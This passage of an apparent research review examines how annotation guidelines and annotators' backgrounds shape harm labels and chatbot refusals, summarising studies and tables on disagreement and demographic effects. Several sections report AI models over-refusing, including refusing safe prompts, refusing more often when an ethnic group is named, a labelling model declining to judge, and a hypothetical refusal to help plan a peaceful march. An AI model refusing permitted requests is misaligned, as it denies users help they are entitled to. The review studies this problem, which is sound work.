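| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
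|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

The models partly followed the criteria. On Civil Comments, when the correct labels for offensive language and harmful intention differed, they got both right in 42% to 74% of cases. But they also flagged many of the mild or quoted expressions that the first criterion excluded. They seem to follow a definition more readily when it concerns a text's wording than when it separates two kinds of harm that usually occur together.

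The correct answers in this study also came from a model. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, and Zhang and colleagues used fixed thresholds to turn the scores into labels. To check these labels, five people with research backgrounds in language processing labelled 200 texts. Their majority label matched the calculated one 82% of the time for offensive language, 84% for intention and 98% for usable detail. Errors in the calculated labels probably lower the models' scores somewhat, but are unlikely to explain scores of 6% or 7%. Newer models may also do better.

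A longer guideline helps, at least on a factual task. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to mark and classify disease names in medical abstracts. In the table, F1 combines the first two percentages.

| Instruction | Marks that were correct | Experts' marks found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 38% | 35% | 0.36 |
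| The experts' full guideline | 57% | 39% | 0.46 |
| Guideline revised by a model | 56% | 45% | 0.50 |
| Guideline revised with a human expert | 67% | 51% | 0.58 |

The original guideline prevented many of GPT-4o's wrong marks but did much less to reduce its omissions. The model often skipped "tumor", for example, which the experts counted as a disease. It also treated MD as the abbreviation for myotonic dystrophy, although the medical vocabulary behind the data set uses DM. Kim and colleagues argue that people learn such conventions in training sessions, whereas a model must be given them in writing. If a definition of disease needs this much revision, a definition of harm may need more, though this task doesn't show how much more.

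A model's safety training can also prevent it from labelling at all. When Xie and colleagues asked a small Llama 3 model to reason step by step about whether a response was a refusal, it often declined to judge because the request was unsafe. Counting those cases as disagreements lowered its kappa to −0.51. The same model scored 0.39 without the reasoning step and 0.81 after training on 2,640 human labels. For this small model, training on labelled examples worked far better than instructions about how to apply the definition.

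The principles in a constitution depend on the same ability. Changing "choose the less harmful response" to "choose the response with less usable detail" will achieve little if the model gives the same verdicts under both. Before training on the labels, a developer could test both wordings on a few hundred pairs of responses and see which verdicts change.

### From changed labels to a changed chatbot

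The evidence is strongest that changing the instructions changes the labels. People decided differently, though sometimes only slightly, when the format changed, when they were asked about a different harm, or when they were asked for facts instead of a verdict. The evidence on agreement between annotators is more mixed. Asking separate questions raised agreement, the choice between scores and comparisons barely affected it, and a conversation about personal experience lowered it.

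There is little evidence on how the wording of instructions affects chatbots' behaviour. Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers, not chatbots. Dai and colleagues trained chatbots, but changed the training method along with the question. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions had caused particular habits, as did Ziegler and colleagues, but neither group tested this.

Researchers could test this properly by randomly assigning annotators to one of two guidelines, having both groups label the same pairs of responses, and training a model on each group's labels in exactly the same way. They would then compare how often the two models refuse harmless and dangerous requests, repeating each training run to see how much the results vary by chance. If a model did the annotation, most of the cost would be in the training.

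Counting how many labels changed is not enough to judge the effect of a new wording. Mu and colleagues found with their first human-feedback model that a very small share of the data can cause widespread over-refusal. If a new wording changes a few hundred labels and most of them concern medicine, the average may hardly move while the chatbot stops answering questions about paracetamol.

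## What models learn about refusing when the guideline is silent

No guideline covers every pair of responses. Two instructions may favour different responses, or none may apply, but the annotator still has to choose and the model still learns from the choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) calls this latitude alignment discretion and compares it with the discretion of judges, who also apply general principles to unforeseen cases. Legal precedents build up slowly, so courts have time to correct mistakes, but a trained model can repeat an annotator's choice in millions of conversations.

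### Sorting pairs by what the principles decide

Buyl and colleagues studied how often written principles settle a comparison, and what annotators do when the principles don't. They used Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and a successor to BeaverTails described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). Neither data set comes with a full list of principles, so the researchers borrowed 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project for drawing up a chatbot's principles with its users. These include being as helpful as possible and not acting as if giving official professional advice.

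For each pair of responses, they asked GPT-4o 21 separate questions: which response better follows this principle, or does neither? They then sorted the pairs into three groups:

- **consensus**, where at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other;
- **conflict**, where each response has at least one principle in its favour;
- **indifference**, where no principle favours either response.

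In one conversation from Anthropic's data, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a CV and get a job as a lawyer. The first response apologises and asks whether the CV is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. The second offers to help fix the CV. GPT-4o labelled "avoid professional advice" and "prioritize common good" as favouring the first response, and "be helpful" and "be non-threatening" as favouring the second. The principles therefore conflict, and the annotator chose the first response. This counts as four wins, because each of the two principles favouring the first response beats each of the two favouring the second.

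If "be helpful" and "be non-threatening" had been the only principles that favoured either response, there would have been a consensus for the second. Buyl and colleagues would then call the annotator's choice of the first arbitrary, because it would have gone against every principle that favoured a response.

They use the Bradley-Terry formula, with principles in place of responses, to turn the wins into a weight for each principle, much as chess ratings turn results into a score for each player. The weights rank the principles for each annotator, and the researchers compare two rankings by the percentage of pairs of principles that appear in the opposite order. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed rankings 100%, and unrelated ones should score about 50%.

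The training label leaves all of this out. From the CV example, a model could learn not to help with fraud, but it could equally learn to apologise or to ask a question instead of helping.

### How often annotators went against the principles

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference, and each principle on its own favored neither response in more than half the pairs in each data set. Where there was a consensus, annotators went against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

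A developer can't remove the need for discretion by writing more principles. As Buyl and colleagues point out, extra principles leave fewer pairs undecided but probably create more conflicts. Making each principle more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs that no principle covers.

"Arbitrary" is too strong for the 28.9%, because the annotators had never seen these principles. Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response and let them decide what counted as harm. If only "be helpful" and "be obedient" favour a response, an annotator who rejects it as slightly more harmful has followed Anthropic's instruction, yet the method counts the choice as arbitrary. The PKU-SafeRLHF results support this objection. Annotators went against the consensus in 20.0% of cases when choosing the more helpful response and 14.0% when choosing the safer one, so the rate depends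 partly on what they were asked.

The method also relies on GPT-4o to apply each principle correctly, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even "reject cruelty" takes judgement to apply. When they included GPT-4o among the annotators they compared, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this mainly shows that its choices as an annotator match its own application of the principles.

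### How far the models copied people's priorities

The annotators of Anthropic's data gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle took priority in every conflict. They gave the least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one would expect from people looking for harm.

Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on each data set, then used these reward models to train language models with RLHF. The table shows how often each annotator went against a consensus, and how much its ranking of principles differed from the human annotators' ranking.

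| Annotator | Against consensus, Anthropic | Against consensus, PKU | Difference in ranking, Anthropic | Difference in ranking, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
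| Mistral 7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The reward models reproduced people's unwritten priorities fairly well. They also departed from the consensus less often than people did, perhaps because training on tens of thousands of labels averages out some individual mistakes. Annotators' unwritten habits can therefore pass into a reward model without anyone intending it.

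Buyl and colleagues found that RLHF didn't bring the language models they studied any closer to people's priorities, and they conclude that RLHF may not be enough to transfer human discretion to a model. But they measured a model's priorities by asking it which of two responses was better, and RLHF trains a model to write responses rather than judge them. A model could start refusing far more requests without changing its judgments of which response is better. They also left out pairs on which a model expressed no preference, so the results for each model may describe a different set of pairs. Training models and counting their refusals is a more informative way to find out what they learn about refusing.

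### What the harmlessness data contains

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) first read a large sample of Anthropic's data. They then took about 4,200 responses, a random tenth of those that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful, and sorted them into three kinds.

Only 11.8% of the responses that crowdworkers chose were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, by repeating the question, producing nonsense or saying that it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. The researchers sorted the conversations themselves and judged each one once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a moderate error rate wouldn't change the overall pattern much.

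The missing definition of harm explains some of this. Crowdworkers' attempts to provoke the model ranged from prompts about violent crime to a question about what to write with alphabet soup. But a definition wouldn't have solved the problem of the 43.7%, because an annotator who is given two harmful responses and can't reject both has to choose a harmful one. Meta had the same problem in about a third of its Llama 2 safety comparisons, but it recorded which responses were unsafe, so its researchers could at least see the problem.

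The failed responses matter more for refusals. If annotators usually prefer "I don't understand" to a harmful answer, a model can learn to respond to difficult subjects by saying it doesn't understand. Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three versions of each of three small models that had no previous safety training. One version learned from the helpfulness data only, one from all the data, and one from the data without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested each version on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes safe requests that sound dangerous.

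| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, all data | Safe prompts refused, no identity terms | Unsafe prompts refused, all data | Unsafe prompts refused, no identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

All three models learned from the harmlessness data to refuse unsafe prompts, along with between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs after training on all the data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone.

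### Whose questions the models refused

In Anthropic's data, "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness prompts, partly because many crowdworkers tried to provoke the model with racist remarks. "Old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts.

To see whether this affected refusals, Chehbouni and colleagues put each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on all the data refused 92% of the safe prompts when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", but only 30% when it was "young" and 20% when it was "older". The rest of the prompt was the same, so a policy about discrimination could hardly justify the difference, and nobody at Anthropic had asked for it. It probably came from the prompts that crowdworkers happened to write.

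Removing prompts with identity terms lowered refusals for almost all the groups. This is reasonable evidence that the models had linked those terms with harm. However, the filtered data was also smaller, and two of the three models also refused noticeably fewer unsafe prompts. The effect may be weaker in larger models, which have more general knowledge.

The counts are also rough. Chehbouni and colleagues looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a confused apology counted as a refusal. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training affects models' cultural knowledge, shows how much such errors can matter. A model had labelled 218,901 responses as refusals, and a check based on human labels suggested that 36.5% of them weren't. Correcting the labels reduced the average effect from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, but for one small model the effect fell from 20.5 to 1.9. That small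 model tended to ramble off topic, and the labelling model had labelled this as refusal. A confused apology is as useless as a refusal to someone who asked an ordinary question, but a developer would need to fix it differently.

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's work. Half of them mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as unavoidable. Chehbouni and colleagues respond that some of the lost helpfulness comes from poor data. The trade-off is real when a user asks how to kill someone, because an answer would be both helpful and harmful. But refusing a safe question because it names an ethnic group makes the model less helpful without preventing any harm.

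### Categories and severity levels

The handbook for PKU-SafeRLHF leaves fewer decisions to annotators. They check each question and answer against 19 categories of harm, up from 14 in BeaverTails, and assign anything unsafe one of three severity levels.

| Level | Typical effect | What it takes to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a limited effect on society, with no law broken | Simple personal measures |
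| Moderate | Noticeable damage to people, possibly death, and possibly a crime | A government or professional agency |
| Severe | Mass casualties, or large economic or environmental losses | National or international resources |

The handbook also covers how a model should refuse. In one example, a user asks how to hurt people with sulphuric acid. The handbook ranks a refusal that explains the danger and how to treat a burn as more helpful than "Sorry, I can't help you." An annotator who follows this example teaches the model to prefer an informative refusal to a bare one.

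Annotators must still use discretion on some pairs. In response to a request for the best way to hack a government database, two answers both recommended deceptive emails. Both received the same two categories and the level "severe", so these labels didn't show which was less harmful. The handbook requires annotators to choose the less harmful response unless the two are very similar, and they chose the second.

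More detailed instructions also carry more of their writers' values. In its example of a protest against the government, the handbook rates a plan for armed revolt as severe harm and a plan to spread misleading posts and then organise demonstrations as moderate. Few people would object to that order, but the list of examples also rates an organised, unauthorised, medium-sized protest as moderate harm and private discussion of "reactionary topics" as minor harm. A model trained on such labels might decline to help someone plan a peaceful march because it is following the definition correctly.

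GPT-4 fills part of the remaining gap. Annotators see its suggested labels and analysis before they decide, and it also does the first quality check. Ji and colleagues report that the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time and with GPT-4 82.3% of the time, but these figures don't show how often people would agree without the suggestions. The suggestions also make it harder to interpret the lower rate of choices against a consensus in PKU-SafeRLHF. The categories may have helped, but the rate may also be lower because GPT-4, which assisted with the labels, and GPT-4o, a model from the same company that judged the principles, make similar judgments.

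The choice of prompts limits what the data can teach about over-refusal. Models wrote 77.6% of the prompts and were instructed to write harmful questions that nobody would want a chatbot to answer. The data can teach a model to tell good replies to dangerous requests from bad ones, but it contains much less about innocent requests that only sound dangerous. The researchers did not report how often their trained models refused these innocent requests.

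### Refusals that give no reason

Even a justified refusal may not show a model why refusing was justified. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected 8,650 refusals from public data sets, mostly chatbot logs and collections of instructions with answers. They divided the refusals into 16 categories of two broad types. The first type covers things a model should not do, such as revealing someone's private details or helping with a crime. The second covers things it cannot do, such as describing an event that happened after its training or fixing a program that the user forgot to include. Some refusals belong to both types, such as declining to draw a violent picture when the model can't draw.

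Four people independently labelled 501 of the refusals. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.42 to 0.59. All four chose the same single category for 27% of the refusals, and for about 10% they used four or more categories between them. The researchers had deliberately chosen unusual refusals, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher. They attributed much of the disagreement to refusals that gave no clear reason, which annotators then had to infer from the request.

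A model in training has the same difficulty. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" may follow a request for someone's address, a question about tomorrow's lottery numbers or an instruction to draw a cat. If the response doesn't state the reason, the model has to find whatever these requests have in common. von Recum and colleagues did not train chatbots on their categories, so their work doesn't show whether stating the reason would reduce over-refusal. Their collection contained no requests about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it reveals little about the refusal data that companies keep private.

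### Surface words and rules

The easiest cue for a model to learn is often a single word. Suppose "kill" appears in 100 training requests and refusing is correct for 95 of them. A model that refuses every request containing "kill" is right 95% of the time, so training does little to teach it a subtler rule. If the developer adds 90 harmless requests containing the word, the same rule is right only half the time.

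Two requests can show what a model has learned. One user asks how much paracetamol will kill a headache without harming the liver. Another asks how many paracetamol tablets would dissolve unnoticed in a flatmate's tea. A model that follows a rule against helping to poison people answers the first and refuses the second, while one that reacts to alarming words such as "kill" may do the opposite. Over-refusal and dangerous compliance can therefore have the same cause, and making the model more cautious overall would fix only the dangerous compliance.

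Recent work suggests that many needless refusals come from surface wording. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites earlier research that traced over-refusal to the attention models pay to harmful-sounding words, and measures the effect of each word. But words that don't sound harmful can also cue a refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers used GPT-4o to remove the openly harmful words from harmful training requests. "Write a step-by-step guide to making a bomb at home" would become "Write a step-by-step guide to making something at home". They call what remains a refusal trigger. In the internal representations of the models they studied, the harmless requests that a model refused were closer to these triggers than the ones it answered.

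A model can learn too broad a lesson from a refusal even when every label in its data set is correct. For example, if the data include a refusal to explain how to build a bomb but nothing that shows a step-by-step guide to making bread is fine, the model may learn to refuse step-by-step guides in general. Mu and colleagues found a similar gap in OpenAI's data.

In other cases, the labels themselves are doubtful. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected 1,275 prompts that were difficult for a safety classifier. They asked people to write down what the user was trying to achieve, then judge whether the prompt was harmful. The new labels matched the original ones on only 72% of prompts. The new labels aren't necessarily right, since these were hard cases and the annotators agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.55), but the mismatch suggests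 that asking about the user's aim can lead to different decisions.

Ferrao and colleagues then trained classifiers to state the user's intention before giving a verdict. On real conversations, one classifier sometimes described a harmless intention correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of a keyword. A version rewarded for both faithful descriptions of the intention and correct labels had an F1 score of 0.958 on XSTest, compared with 0.904 for a version rewarded only for correct labels, but it scored slightly lower on two of the other four tests. These were classifiers, not chatbots, but if a company used one to screen requests, its mistakes would affect users.

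A model may also refuse needlessly because it is following its rule correctly. If a policy forbids any mention of drug doses, refusing the paracetamol question isn't over-refusal as defined here. The developer then has to change the policy, because more examples labelled under the old one would only strengthen the refusal. If the policy allows the answer, the developer should look for harmless medical questions in the training data and check whether the preferred responses answer them.

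## Whether annotators' backgrounds change their judgements of harm

Suppose the four annotators who preferred the paracetamol refusal are men and the one who preferred the answer is a woman. This gives the developer little evidence that women see the request differently, because if exactly one of the five disagrees, there is a one-in-five chance that it will be the woman even if gender makes no difference.

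Studies that compare groups of annotators with different backgrounds often find that the groups judge harm differently. But studies that try to predict one person's judgement from age, gender or ethnicity mostly find that these facts hardly help. Both results can be true of the same data, and they have different implications for recruiting annotators.

### 104 raters and 350 conversations

Most data sets have three to five labels for each item, which is too few to compare groups of annotators. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection with many more labels for each item, built from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the part meant for comparing groups within one country, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers then removed 19 people for poor work, such as rating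 suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were 57 women and 47 men. The Asian, Black, Latine (Latin American) and White groups had between 21 and 25 members each, and 13 people were multiracial.

Each rater answered 16 safety questions, such as whether the conversation could directly help someone cause serious harm, incited hatred, contained misinformation or promoted a brand. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall rating was "unsafe". If they gave no "yes" but at least one "unsure", it was "unsure". About 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

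This rule makes raters look stricter than most of their answers suggest. If a rater clicked "yes" by mistake on 2% of the questions, independently, 28% of safe conversations would count as unsafe for that rater. The rule also affects agreement. Two raters count as agreeing if one objects to a false claim about vaccines and the other objects to praise for a brand in the same conversation. Two raters who give the same answer to 15 questions and differ only on the one about politics may count as disagreeing completely. An apparent difference between groups could therefore come from a single question that has little to do with danger.

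Even with this rule, the raters were more lenient than Google's safety experts. On 30% of the conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the raters' majority label was "safe", while the reverse happened on 4%. These experts write the guidelines for raters, so a company studying how backgrounds affect its labels should include its own staff in the comparison.

### Agreement inside and outside a group

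Two groups could each call a third of the conversations unsafe but choose different ones, so comparing averages is not enough. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, instead measure whether members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

They measure agreement within the group with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with outsiders with a version of alpha that compares members only with non-members. An index of 1 means that membership makes no difference. To test whether a result could be due to chance, they shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times, keep the ratings fixed, and count how often the shuffled groups produce a more extreme result.

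On DICES, neither age nor gender had a significant effect by itself. These are the groups whose index differed significantly from 1:

| Group | Number of people | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
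| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

With this many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Only the index for White men stayed significant after correcting for this, and it is based on nine people. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute these men's agreement to a strong tendency to answer "safe", which the men chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". This probably doesn't fully explain the agreement, because alpha already corrects for how often people choose each label.

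Asian women had an index below 1, meaning that they agreed with other raters more than with one another. A developer who recruited a few of them to represent the group would therefore get differing views. Some combinations of ethnicity and age had too few members for a reliable test.

Differences between countries are better documented. The researchers applied the same method to D3, a collection of 4,554 social media comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after the correction. Age mattered too, especially in combination with region. In China and culturally related countries, the index was 2.23 for people over 50 but 0.41 for people aged 30 to 50. Those over 50 had an alpha of only 0.137 among themselves, and their index was high mainly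 because they agreed even less with everyone else (0.061).

### Reasons for the disagreement

A low alpha doesn't show why people disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to find the reasons behind the DICES labels. For each rater, they trained a simple model made of rules such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". They then compared each rater's rules with those of a model trained on the expert labels.

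Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others marked replies as unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question when they thought it should have objected, and the instructions did not clearly cover such replies. Recruiting different people would not solve these problems, which come from the task or the guideline.

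The researchers also found differences between groups. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot eventually changed the subject to Mount Everest, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. Raters with a college degree objected to a reply suggesting tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while those with a high school education or less did not. Each example comes from a single conversation. The analysis also appears to include the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, so careless work may explain some of the misreading.

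How much groups differ can also depend on the question. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated AI-generated images from 0 to 4, first for how harmful they found each image and then for how harmful they thought others would find it.

| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |

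The difference between Black and White raters was 0.43 on the first question and 0.20 on the second, and the difference between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Average ratings for the three age groups were almost identical on both questions. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with women's two ratings closer together than men's. A guideline writer could therefore reduce group differences by asking about other people's reactions. But annotators would then be guessing, and these results don't show whether they guess well.

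### PRISM and the choice of topic

PRISM, where Ghafouri and colleagues found conflicting scores for identical replies, covers many more countries than DICES. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, and aimed for a sample of 300 from each of the UK and the US that would mirror the country's population. Participants chose their own topics, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, and rated the replies from "terrible" to "perfect" without being given a definition of a good reply.

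People's backgrounds somewhat influenced what they discussed. Of the many links tested between identity and topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people elsewhere.

Participants' favourite models also differed by region. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, and one Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation is probably noise, since rankings from random samples of 100 people varied widely. People in different regions also asked different questions, so a model may have lost places because of the topics they raised.

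Participants in PRISM disagreed even when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists. PRISM is good evidence that people want different things from a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that groups judge the same harm differently, because participants did not all rate the same material.

### Traits of people and of requests

In PluriHarms, 100 annotators living in the United States all rated the same 150 requests. Li and colleagues collected ten demographic facts and 21 psychological measures about each annotator, covering values, moral concerns, empathy and familiarity with AI.

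Features of the requests explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. People gave higher ratings to requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to requests involving psychological or social harm. They disagreed most about requests written to be moderately to fairly harmful, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

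Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in their harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online, or who used social media more, rated requests as more harmful. Men, liberals and more educated people rated them as less harmful. Ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings by themselves, though ethnicity slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

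The 2.3% figure understates the importance of annotators' traits, because most of the variation in ratings comes from some requests being much more dangerous than others, which no trait could explain. However, the evidence for particular traits is also weaker than it looks. The analysis accounted for differences between requests, but not for some annotators being stricter than others for reasons unrelated to the traits studied. If one heavy user of social media happens to be very strict, the analysis treats that person's 150 ratings almost like 150 separate pieces of evidence that heavy users are stricter.

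In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four collections of harmful language with over 8,000 annotators and estimated each annotator's general strictness separately. In the two collections they analysed in full, no background characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Earlier analysis of one of these, POPQUORN, had found differences between groups, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that accounting for individual strictness may have removed those differences. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss a weak one.

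Some effects appeared only for certain texts. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings of offensiveness more than younger people's. Maurer and colleagues cite *Annotators with Attitudes* as finding that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than others did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. Averaging ratings across both kinds of text could hide these differences. The patterns varied considerably between the four data sets, so a developer can't assume that a group difference in one will appear in another.

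### The ecological fallacy

In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson warned against using group averages to infer what individuals are like, a mistake now known as the ecological fallacy. Even if women on average rate comments as more toxic than men do, a particular woman may not.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict how individuals label toxicity. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 people. To Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' classifier, which has an output layer for each annotator, they added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they trained another version with people assigned to groups at random.

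For women's labels, the F1 score was 62.2 without the group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones. For men's labels, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference was significant for any of the four characteristics.

This was a demanding test because the classifier had already learned from each person's own labels. Knowing that someone is a woman adds little once you have seen how she rates comments. A fairer test would be whether background helps the classifier predict the labels of people whose labels were not in its training data.

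*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether background information helps a small Llama model predict individual annotators' ratings, using five data sets, including DICES. For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved predictions, but adding an identification number for each annotator improved them much more. For new annotators, background information made almost no difference.

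The researchers found that the improvement for familiar annotators came mainly from people with a unique combination of characteristics. If a data set contains only one Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree, that description identifies her as precisely as an ID number would. The model had learned how these individuals rate texts, but little about how the groups they belong to rate them.

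These results conflict with those of Fleisig and colleagues, who found that demographic details made predictions of individual annotators' ratings more accurate. The choice of texts may explain part of the difference. Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 study used comments with many kinds of toxicity, and they expected group information to help more when a text is about the annotator's own group. This is the case when gay people rate homophobic comments, for example, but a question about paracetamol isn't about any of the annotators' demographic groups.

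Annotators' values and experience may be more useful than their demographics, but they don't closely match demographic groups. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) collected people's judgements of which messages from YouTube users were unacceptable, along with a measure of their moral concerns. Their moral profiles varied widely within each gender and generation, so recruiting by gender or age would be a poor way to get a range of moral views.

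### A real difference that hardly helps to predict one person

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain how both sets of results can be right. They write each person's judgement as a sum:

judgement = average for everyone + shift for the person's background + individual remainder

Suppose equal numbers of women and men judge one reply, and 55% of the women and 45% of the men call it harmful. If "harmful" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the overall average is 0.50, and the shift from that average is +0.05 for women and −0.05 for men. If a woman says "harmful", her judgement of 1 is the sum of the overall average (0.50), the shift for women (0.05) and an individual remainder (0.45), which is nine times as large as the shift.

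Someone guessing a person's answer without knowing their gender would be right half the time. Guessing "harmful" for women and "harmless" for men would raise this to 55%. The developer could also take majority votes from panels containing only women or only men.

| People on the panel | Chance that a panel of women says "harmful" | Chance that a panel of men says "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
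| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

As the panel grows, individual differences cancel out, leaving the shift that all its members share. That shift can therefore determine a large panel's label even if it barely helps to predict one person's answer.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they gave language models information about the raters. The models they prompted predicted individual ratings with a balanced accuracy of 58.7% without the information and at most 58.9% with it. But the squared error in predicting an item's average rating fell by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of this improvement may be mechanical. Without information about the raters, a model has no basis for predicting different yes-or-no answers for different raters, so the average of its predictions tends to be too close to 0 or 1. But this doesn't explain why the models' direct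 estimates of the average also improved.

The example also helps to interpret the small percentages in this research. In the DICES data, no single characteristic explained more than 1.7% of the variation in people's ratings of the same conversation. The most any characteristic explained was 2.6% for POPQUORN and 6.2% for the comments rated in 21 countries. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

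Groups can differ noticeably on average even when membership explains very little of the variation. In the example, gender explains only 1% of the variation, although women and men differ by 10 percentage points. With two equal groups and an even split of opinion, the share explained is the square of the difference between the groups (0.10² = 0.01). On that basis, 1.7% would correspond to a difference of about 13 points and 6.2% to about 25. These are rough figures, because real data sets have more than two groups and opinion on most items isn't evenly split.

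### What this means for recruiting annotators

A developer who recruits annotators from only one group risks shifting many labels in the same direction, and hiring more people from that group would only make the shift more consistent. The mix of annotators therefore matters for the data set, even if each comparison gets only one label. If a developer assigns comparisons at random to a varied group, the effects of the annotators' backgrounds will roughly balance out over thousands of comparisons.

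Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate what happens when different groups of people choose a model for everyone. A model chosen by 100 White Americans suited the US population as a whole slightly better than one chosen by a representative 100, but it left non-White participants worse off. Very small panels also tended to choose worse models than larger ones, so variety doesn't make up for having too few people. The simulations only covered choices between existing models and did not test training a model on one group's ratings.

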